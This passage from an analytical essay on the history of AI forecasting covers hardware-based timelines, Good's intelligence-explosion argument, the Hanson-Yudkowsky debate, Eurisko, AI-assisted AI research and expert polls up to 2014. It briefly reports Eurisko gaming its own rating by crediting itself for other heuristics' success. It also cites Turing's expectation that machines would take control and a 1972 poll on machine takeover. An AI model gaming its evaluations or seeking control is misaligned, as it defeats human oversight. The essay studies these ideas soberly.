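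He used the same idea to explain away the field's earlier failures. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers also moved to cheaper machines, from multimillion-dollar ones in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The power available to a typical program therefore stayed at about a million instructions a second for thirty years, enough by Moravec's scale for an insect. Once it began to grow in the 1990s, programs that read print and transcribed speech became useful. Bostrom concluded that the past stagnation of AI was weak evidence about its future. That goes too far, because expert systems had failed for lack of knowledge that a faster processor would not have supplied.

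### Allen, Greaves and the "complexity brake"

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who also funded brain research, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

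They based this on what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, so knowledge does not accelerate the way chips do. They believed that the same brake applied to AI research and that duplicating a brain would not avoid it. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because the engineer also has to know how the parts work together.

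In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, which Kurzweil had written partly to answer earlier critics who said that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated. He argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen feared, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. The brain's billions of circuits must therefore repeat a much smaller number of designs. As evidence that software was improving, he cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

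The genome's size does limit how much design evolution can have put into the brain, and Moravec and Bostrom had used versions of this argument too. But a short set of instructions can still be very hard to find, and the genome's instructions work only inside a living cell whose chemistry does much of the construction. The planning example shows that algorithms can improve quickly once researchers have a well-defined problem and a method that already solves it, but in 2011 they had neither for general intelligence.

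Allen and Greaves gave no figures of their own. AI Impacts comments that their case depends on progress being too slow to reach its goal by 2045, and that they give too little evidence to judge this. Slow progress and a long distance would not by themselves show that 34 years are too few. Their scepticism about neuroscience has held up well. They were unlucky in their scepticism about building intelligence from scratch, because the ImageNet result came a year later, from a network that owed little to new knowledge of the brain.

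### The hardware forecasts against real machines

The comparisons in the table are approximate because operations, instructions and bits are not quite the same units, and because graphics cards reach their speeds with less precise arithmetic than supercomputers use.

| Forecast | Machine expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: a million PDP-10s | $1 million, about 1986 | Missed: the Cray-2 of 1985 had about a thousandth of the power and cost over $10 million |
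| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ | $10 million, before 2010 | Met by 2004, for about $6 million |
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ | $1,000, by 2030 | Met around 2020, with a graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ | $1,000, before 2030 | Nearly met in 2025, by a $2,000 graphics card |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer, 2004–08 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998: 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer, 2015–24 | Met in 2018 |
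| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000, about 2019 | Missed by a factor of over 1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer, about 2010 | Met in 2011 |

This is a good record except for Moravec's first forecast and Kurzweil's forecast for the personal computer, which both assumed that the fall in prices would speed up. The $2,000 graphics card of 2025 cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, not counting the rest of the computer.

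Engineers had repeatedly warned that the trend was about to end. Moravec described two such warnings, in the mid-1970s and in 1996, and trusted the industry to overcome the new obstacles as it had the earlier ones. He was mostly right. Individual processors stopped getting much faster around 2005, but manufacturers used more of them in parallel. Bostrom had noted that brain-like calculations are easy to divide among processors, and so is the training of neural networks.

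Supercomputers also improved because governments spent more on them. The fastest machine of late 2024 was more than a million times as fast as the 1997 machine Bostrom cited, an average of one doubling every 16 months. But it cost about $600 million, while the large machines he mentioned had cost less than $100 million.

### Computing power and ability

Supercomputers had matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power by 2005, but in 2014 no machine was close to human-level intelligence, so hardware alone was clearly not enough. From 2012, however, the abilities of neural networks began to rise with computing power, and the connection became very close once researchers started to train large language models.

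The relevant measure of computing power was the total number of operations used in training. The ImageNet network of 2012 took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³, and outsiders estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 took more than 10²⁶. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as its makers add computing power, data and parameters. Researchers could use the curve to predict a model's average error, but they still could not use it to predict when a model would learn to do a particular job.

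These numbers are evidence against part of McCarthy's objection. At a million instructions a second, training the ImageNet network would have taken about 15,000 years, so nobody could have used a PDP-10 to find out that the method worked. A cleverer program might conceivably have achieved the same result on the old machines, as McCarthy hoped, but nobody has found one. He was right that the ideas of 1976 were not sufficient, since researchers still had to popularise backpropagation and invent attention.

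Moravec came closest to describing how this would work. In 1998 he suggested that supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from large sets of examples, and that the makers would copy the results into vast numbers of cheaper machines. Companies now train and distribute language models in much this way. But he also thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to develop one artificial human when real ones were plentiful. He overlooked an implication of his own idea of copying, which is that a company can justify spending an enormous amount on training if millions of customers then use the same model.

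Bostrom was less accurate about how the software would be developed. He expected it to come from neuroscience, and wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well. The ImageNet network was far larger and learned by backpropagation, as its even larger successors still do. Kurzweil also expected the software to come from working out how the brain operates.

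Moravec also got the order of events wrong. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) forecast robots with the competence of reptiles by 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, robots as smart as monkeys by 2030, and human-like reasoning only between 2030 and 2040. He assumed machines would have to follow roughly the path of evolution. Reasoning came first, and by 2026 no robot on sale could reliably do the kitchen work he had assigned to the first generation.

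The forecasts look better on timing. A brain working at 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²³ in thirty years, and one working at 10¹⁷ performs about 10²⁶. Training runs moved through this range between 2020 and 2025, as language models acquired a broad set of human skills. Running a model also takes about as much computing power as Moravec supposed. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each piece of text and produces 50 pieces a second performs about 10¹³ operations a second. These matches are suggestive, but the top of the range is a thousand times the bottom, and the models were trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime.

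The forecasts' success was also partly luck. Between 2012 and 2025, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, much faster than any of the three forecasters expected hardware to improve. Most of the difference came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. If spending on AI had stayed at its 2012 level, computers would have been just as cheap in the 2020s, but large language models would have arrived many years later.

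## The argument that machines would pass the human level

Forecasts based on computing power gave a date by which machines might match the brain, but no strong reason to expect that machines would then far surpass it. Better hardware alone would take them past the human level only as fast as chips improved. Most writers who expected faster progress relied on an argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War.

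### Good's argument

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that most writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument takes up only a few sentences:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
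3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Some of these will be more intelligent than the machine that designed them, and will design better ones still.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

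The fourth step relies on the first machine having been designed by people, who presumably did the best they could. A better designer should be able to improve on their work, unless the first machine is already as good as a machine can be.

Good's 1965 definition assumes part of his conclusion, because a machine that far surpasses everyone has already passed the human level. His argument therefore cannot explain how a human-level machine would get that far. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had imagined a machine with only the latent intelligence of a newborn Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor.

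Neither version specifies how big each improvement will be or how long it will take. An endless series of improvements can have a small total. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time, the machines keep getting better forever but never gain more than 20 points. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the returns to self-improvement do not fall too fast.

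In 1965 Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but in a 1962 article he had given reasons for doubt. He suggested that a brain with more than a certain number of neurons might be impossible to organise, much as a company or a country can be too large. If machine intelligence had a ceiling, people might have to settle for machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as retrieving information. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. He also thought a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead. An editor's note to the article added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make progress slowly.

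### How the returns decide the outcome

A simple recurrence shows what the missing premise does. Let each machine design its successor, and let each gain in ability be r times the previous one:

next gain = r × last gain

The table starts with a machine as good as the best human designers. Its ability is set at 100, and its first gain is 10.

| Redesigns | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
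| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
| 5 | 119 | 150 | 232 |
| 10 | 120 | 200 | 1,233 |

Progress stalls just above the starting point if r is below 1, stays steady if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. In reality r would change over time. If it were above 1 for the first twenty redesigns and then fell, machines would improve greatly in a short time and then level off. Good's conclusion does not require the growth to go on forever.

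The time each redesign takes matters as much as r. If every redesign takes a year, the machine in the middle column needs ten years to reach 200. If more capable machines work proportionally faster, it needs about seven years. But if each redesign takes twice as long as the one before, perhaps because it requires bigger experiments, ten of them take 1,023 years. Even the machine in the right-hand column then completes only six redesigns in the first 63 years, roughly tripling its ability.

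Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last. A small share of the neutrons emerged only after a delay, so the reaction took two minutes to double, and Fermi could watch it for 28 minutes and then shut it down. If the reaction had not relied on delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor. The example shows only that a small change in a feedback process can turn a slow increase into one too fast to stop, and Yudkowsky did not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

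Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", ability grows only with the logarithm of the effort. If every tenfold increase in the number of researchers brought the same fixed gain, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only six such gains. In an "intelligence combustion", machines gradually speed up an economy that keeps growing roughly exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", one system reinvests its gains so quickly that it far outgrows everyone else. Yudkowsky expected the last outcome, but presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

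### Good's dates

Good attached dates to his argument four times. Muehlhauser collected them from the original publications.

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Implied dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972–1989 |
| 1962 | Explosive development of science, as a guess | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not within the century | By 2000 |
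| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 |

He was more careful than Simon. His 1959 forecast applied only if the brain was built within a hundred years, which he thought likely but not certain. In 1962 he estimated the cost at between $50 million and $5 billion, based on the number of neurons in the human cortex. All the predicted dates passed without the machine being built. Between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved 16 years later, or two years for every year that passed.

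Good explained in 1962 why he expected the last stage of developing intelligent machines to be short. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors had human form for only about a million of those years. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more to build, but one equivalent to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Moravec's mistaken forecasts for robots suggest that evolution's timetable is a poor guide to what engineers will find difficult.

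The missed dates suggest that Good underestimated how hard it is to build the first ultraintelligent machine, but they have no bearing on what such a machine would do once it existed. By 1970 he was thinking more about the consequences. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

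### From Turing to Bostrom

Turing had reached a similar conclusion earlier, by different reasoning. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), he said that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Turing was describing machines that learn and share what they learn, and Good added the idea that they would redesign themselves.

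Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI expected human-level machines soon but mostly did not consider machines more intelligent than people. Minsky's 1961 statement that machines might surpass people is evidence against this, especially as he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. If he was right about them, several leading researchers were familiar with the idea. The survey *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) also lists a later discussion by Minsky. Bostrom's claim is more plausible if it means that hardly any of the pioneers worked out the consequences. In 1961, Minsky gave the possibility one sentence and did not say how far machines would surpass people, or how fast.

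Ray Solomonoff, a mathematician who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, added a timetable to the argument in 1985. He supposed that the speed at which computers improve depends on the size of the research community, and that machines as able as human researchers would join it. If this enlarged community takes four years to double its speed, the next doubling takes two years, the one after takes one, and so on. The doublings take eight years in total (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …), at which point the formula gives infinite speed. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". No physical machine can reach it, so the calculation mainly shows that an explosion would follow if each doubling took the same amount of work and the work kept getting faster at this rate.

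Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extrapolated from computer hardware and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computer networks, improved human brains, or people working so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman, among other routes. He distinguished a human-like mind running a million times faster, which he called "weakly" superhuman, from a mind of better quality. A thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast, might never add up to a human insight. If the dog is a fair comparison, Good's argument depends on improvements in quality as well as speed.

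Vinge disagreed with Good about control, arguing that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more a tool of humankind than people are tools of rabbits. He also said that if his forecast was wrong, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. It did not level off, which removed one objection to his forecast but did not show that the forecast was right.

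The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into a formal argument in 2010. Among other additions, he argued that human-level machines would lead to better ones if people built them by an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can improve to get better results. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents cannot get a cleverer child by trying harder. Training a neural network probably is extendible, since developers can use more data and computing power.

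Chalmers also stated the missing premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis". As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If δ is a number of points, this is the middle column of the earlier table, where r equals 1, but if δ is a percentage, the gains compound. Chalmers did not prove the thesis, but by naming it he made clear which premise a critic should attack.

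In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined the speed of a system's improvement as the effort applied to improving it (optimisation power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its ability. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises as fast as ability, growth is linear, and if it rises faster, growth slows down. Bostrom thought that a fast rise was likelier than a slow one and that machines would not pause at the human level, which is a landmark only from a human point of view. He had no measurements of recalcitrance for such a machine because none existed.

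### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecast much faster economic growth without relying on a theory of machine intelligence. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world production over two million years. In his preferred model, production grew exponentially in three modes, each far faster than the one before. If growth sped up again by the same factor as in an earlier change of mode, the new doubling time would be 6.3 years divided by that factor.

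| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time after an equal speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 9 days |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | 16 days |

An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67 million times larger in a year. Hanson admitted it was hard to see how this could happen, but pointed out that the earlier changes would have seemed just as fantastic to people living before them.

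The forecast rests on two speed-ups and depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also tried adding up four exponential curves, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. With that model, the same reasoning gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. The timing was even less certain. In the preferred model, one method implied that the new mode should already have arrived in 1976 or 1996, and another put it in about 2070. When Hanson refitted that model using only data up to 1900, it dated the dominance of industry 40 years later than it did with the full data. In a later abstract, he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

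The data are another weakness. Nobody measured production in prehistoric times, so economists inferred it from rough guesses about population. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had published a mathematical model of long-run growth conceded that, with such poor data, it was not obvious that elaborate mathematics gave more insight than verbal debate. Hanson himself mentions an earlier warning against taking such curves literally, a 1960 article in *Science* that fitted a curve to world population growth in which the population reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

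Bostrom opened his book with Hanson's figures but said he put little weight on them. He thought there were better reasons than curve-fitting to take an intelligence explosion seriously. This seems right. The growth modes show that the economy has sped up enormously before, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks another such change impossible, but they do not identify what would cause it. A reader who already accepts that the next change will come within a century may well suspect machine intelligence, since it is hard to imagine people with ordinary brains doubling an economy in two weeks.

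### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought that machine intelligence could make growth far faster than anything in history. They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world.

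Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to keep using its tools to make better ones, in private, until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

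Yudkowsky answered that better software helped the engineers in Engelbart's loop but left the most important part, their brains, unchanged. In his view the same was true of all human history, because science, writing and computers had added to what people know without changing the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own program would have no such fixed part, so he considered past growth rates a poor guide to its future.

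He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, a total that grows linearly. An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets compound growth. In symbols, y = mt becomes dy/dt = my. He thought the loops in a self-improving AI would be more complicated, and that such a process should either peter out or explode. Anything in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole.

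An AI could keep improving without exploding under a wider range of conditions than he suggested. If its ability grows at a rate proportional to the square root of that ability, starting at 10% a year, it quadruples in twenty years and keeps growing, though by a smaller percentage each year. Growth also continues without exploding for any other power of ability between 0 and 1. The world economy also reinvests what it produces, and for long periods it has grown at a fairly steady rate.

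Yudkowsky's best evidence that returns do not fall quickly came from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as would be normal for a primate of human size, and the improvements leading to it did not take longer and longer to evolve. If natural selection, which works without foresight, did not meet sharply falling returns, a machine that understood its own design might not either, at least up to the human level. He called related evidence from comparing humans with chimpanzees only a "light suggestion" about machines. Evidence from evolution is little help in judging how hard it is to improve a mind beyond the human level, because evolution has left no record there.

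Hanson tested the theory against history. He argued that if changes to the process of thinking matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps look similar in size. He also did not believe that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote hardly helped farmers. Yudkowsky replied that farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation. Hanson also argued that the ability to change one's own design does not bring the wisdom to change it usefully, a point that applies directly to Good's argument.

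Events since 2008 have favoured each of them on different questions. The leading AI companies have usually been only months apart, have learned from each other's methods, and have depended on chips and money from the wider economy, much as Hanson expected. But progress came mostly from general learning methods. Hanson had been sympathetic to Cyc, a project to type in common-sense knowledge by hand, which never produced anything comparable. Their main disagreement remains untested because no AI has yet taken over the work of improving itself.

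### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, made the best-known early attempt at a self-improving program. In 1976, at Stanford, he finished AM, a program that used heuristics to look for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with simple ideas about sets and rediscovered prime numbers, but then stopped finding anything worthwhile. Lenat thought it needed new heuristics for the new concepts, so he wrote Eurisko, which could study and modify its heuristics in the same way as concepts.

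Eurisko became famous for its success in a war game. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of *Traveller*, in which players spend an imaginary budget on spaceships under long and complicated rules. Eurisko designed a fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships. Other players thought it was ridiculous, but Lenat won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and Lenat won again with a new design.

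Lenat contributed a lot to the victories. He went through the program's results each morning, discarded the poor ideas and encouraged the good ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit. When Eurisko modified its own heuristics, the results were mixed. One heuristic gained a high rating without being useful, by adding its name to the list of creators of other successful heuristics.

In the debate, Yudkowsky says that Eurisko made some improvements to its own methods, which led to a few more, but then progress stalled. Lenat and a colleague later gave part of the reason. AM had started with very short programs in the language Lisp, where a small random change often produced another meaningful mathematical idea. As the programs grew longer, most changes produced nonsense. Lenat concluded that a program needs a great deal of knowledge before it can make useful discoveries on its own,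 so he turned to Cyc.

In the recurrence, Eurisko's r was well below 1. This shows that a program's ability to modify itself is not enough for an intelligence explosion, as Hanson said. But it is weak evidence about more capable machines, because Good's argument was about a machine that designs better than people do, and Eurisko was a far worse designer than Lenat.

### How fast chess programs crossed the human range

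Chess ratings make it possible to measure how long machines take to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of the best, though the figures are rough because the programs met different opponents.

| Year | Program | Approximate rating | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,500 | Ordinary club player |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 | Master |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 | Grandmaster |
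| 1997 | Deep Blue | About 2,800, judging by its opponent | World champion |

Chess programs took thirty years to get from club player to champion, gaining an average of a little over 40 rating points a year. By the 2020s, free programs were so far ahead that the world champion had no realistic chance of beating them. This continued improvement supports Bostrom's view that the human level is not a natural stopping place, but the thirty-year climb counts against the idea that machines must cross the human range in a moment.

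Chess also shows steeply diminishing returns, since exponential growth in computing power produced only a steady rise in playing strength. Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 126 million, nearly 800 times as many. Deep Blue's rating was some 550 points higher, a gain of less than 60 for each doubling of speed, and part of that gain came from better scoring of positions.

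But no chess program of that period designed its successor, so there was no feedback loop. AlphaGo Zero had a limited one, because it learned from games against itself, which improved as it did. It started with random moves, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its progress then slowed. The loop was fast because the rules of Go provide a perfect test of whether a change is an improvement, and the test takes almost no computation. Most questions in AI research have no such test, and the experiments are expensive.

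### AI systems in AI research

Language models have provided an early example of the feedback loop Good described. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported on AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. An AI system had therefore helped to make its own successor. For the loop to sustain itself, that 1% saving would have had to lead to another at least as large without further human work, and the report gave no evidence that it would.

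By 2026, the leading companies reported that AI systems wrote most of their new code and carried out a growing share of their research tasks. However, people still chose the questions and judged the answers, and they often had to step in when a task took several hours. Progress would soon have stopped without them, so the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

Research also speeds up less than programming does. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 64% as long as before. The other 60% of the original time goes on tasks such as deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to run. The supply of chips limits how many experiments a company can run, so more AI researchers would not shorten the wait unless they found ways to learn more from each experiment.

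Most of these reports come from the companies themselves, and people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

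Even with good measurements, observers might not be able to tell in time whether the gains will shrink or grow. With r at 0.9 and a first gain of 10 points, five rounds add 41 points, and with r at 1.1 they add 61. Both would look like rapid progress, and an observer who did not know how much people had contributed to each round could easily confuse them. But the first can never add more than 100 points, while the second has no limit until r falls.

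## Polls of experts, 1972–2014

Because nobody could measure how hard the missing software would be to write, or how much each machine would improve on the last, some researchers asked experts for an overall judgement. By 2014 researchers had run only a handful of polls of experts about human-level machines. Müller and Bostrom discuss four that came before their own: one that Donald Michie reported in 1973, a vote at a conference in 2006, and small polls by Seth Baum and two colleagues in 2009 and by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom in 2011.

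| Year | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists | Years until a computing system shows intelligence at adult human level | Median choice: 50 years, or 2022 |
| 2006 | 123 voters at AI@50, an anniversary conference at Dartmouth | Earliest that machines will simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years; 41% never |
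| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | Year with a 50% chance of a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, passing a Turing test, or doing Nobel-level research | Exam 2030; Turing test 2040; research 2045 |
| 2011 | 35 people at the Winter Intelligence Conference | Year with a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence | Median 2050 |
| 2012–13 | 170 replies from four groups | Year with a 50% chance of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | Median 2040 |

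The results look similar, except for the 2006 vote. But the questions differ, and most of the samples consist of people who happened to attend a particular conference.

### The 1972 poll

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) printed the results of the 1972 poll only as a graph. He introduced them by warning that there was no objective basis for predicting progress, so he could only record samples of opinion. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

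Müller and Bostrom reprint the points on the graph as percentages: 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to only 62%, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. No whole number of people out of 67 rounds to 17%, and AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives the number of respondents as 63, close to the total of 62. If the figures are counts, 18 people expected adult-level machines within twenty years, 19 chose fifty years and 25 chose longer.

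Most of these computer scientists were therefore much more cautious than Simon and Minsky had been in the 1960s. They answered in the year Lighthill finished his critical survey, before it was published. The answer choices were widely spaced, so anyone who expected a wait of 35 years had to pick 20 or 50. Even so, AI Impacts found that the median predicted wait was not much shorter than in recent polls.

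The poll also included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie did not define a takeover or give the number of answers, so the result is only a rough sign of opinion, but it shows that the idea was familiar to researchers in 1972. Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life.

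In June 1972 Michie, McCarthy and eight other researchers met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. One danger they considered was that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Powell (2023) argues that the researchers predicted such risks but put off acting on them until the technology was more capable, and that they were disingenuous in claiming it was too early to speculate.

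### Votes at conferences

The AI@50 conference brought together the surviving participants of the 1956 workshop, many other prominent researchers and a group of graduate students. They voted on multiple-choice questions, and 23 of the 123 voters (19%) expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years.

On the same day the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to create a "machine simulation of human thought". Of 89 voters, 44 (49%) chose fifty years or less, including five who thought people already understood enough. Some of the difference between the two results may come from the 34 people who voted only on the other question. Voters may also have expected a long delay between understanding thought and building a machine that thinks. But the other question's phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence",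 which echoes the Dartmouth proposal, sets a very high standard. Someone who expected machines to do nearly all jobs could still doubt that they would ever have a human sense of humour.

The 2009 conference attracted people interested in building general intelligence, and they expected it much sooner. Only 21 answered the survey, on paper and not anonymously. With so few respondents, two or three people can move the median by several years.

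Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, objects that most such polls surveyed groups that were mainly not AI scientists, were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or were not chosen by an objective criterion. The only exception he found was one of the four groups in the 2012–2013 poll.

### The four groups of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire by email to four groups:

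- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organised. Most did no technical work, and many doubted that progress would be easy.
- AGI: people at two conferences held in Oxford in December 2012, most of them technical researchers who wanted the field to return to general intelligence.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
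- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic.

The table gives each group's median year for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
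| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies, and its median, 2040, was also the combined median. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. Averaging the four medians, which gives each group equal weight, produces 2047. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the date as a range, "around 2040–2050".

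Somewhat fewer than 170 people replied, because anyone in more than one group received a single questionnaire but their answer counted once for each group.

AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* mistakenly gives the TOP100 medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all respondents. This makes the most eminent group's median 50% date appear ten years earlier than it was.

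About two-thirds of the replies came from the PT-AI and AGI groups, who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. They knew who was asking, and 58% of them replied, compared with 16% of the other two groups. People who think the subject is confused are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused, saying the questions were biased and "a waste of time".

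To test for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them to answer. Only three did. The one from PT-AI gave later dates than that group's medians, and the two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than theirs. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates. However, the other 25 had ignored or refused several requests, and the most determined sceptics were probably among them.

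The TOP100 group is the most useful of the four because its members did not select themselves by attending a particular conference, but only 29 of them replied. Ranking researchers by career citations also favours people who became known for older methods, who were not necessarily the best judges of deep learning in 2013.

### Medians, averages and "never"

The median 50% date was 2040, but the average was 2081. Respondents chose from a list of years that ran from 2012 to 5000, so nobody could answer more than 28 years before 2040, while a few answered centuries after it. One person choosing 3000 instead of 2040 would raise the average by about six years. Changing an answer from one date after 2040 to a later one would not move the median, which depends only on how many answers fall on each side. The median is therefore the better guide to the typical respondent.

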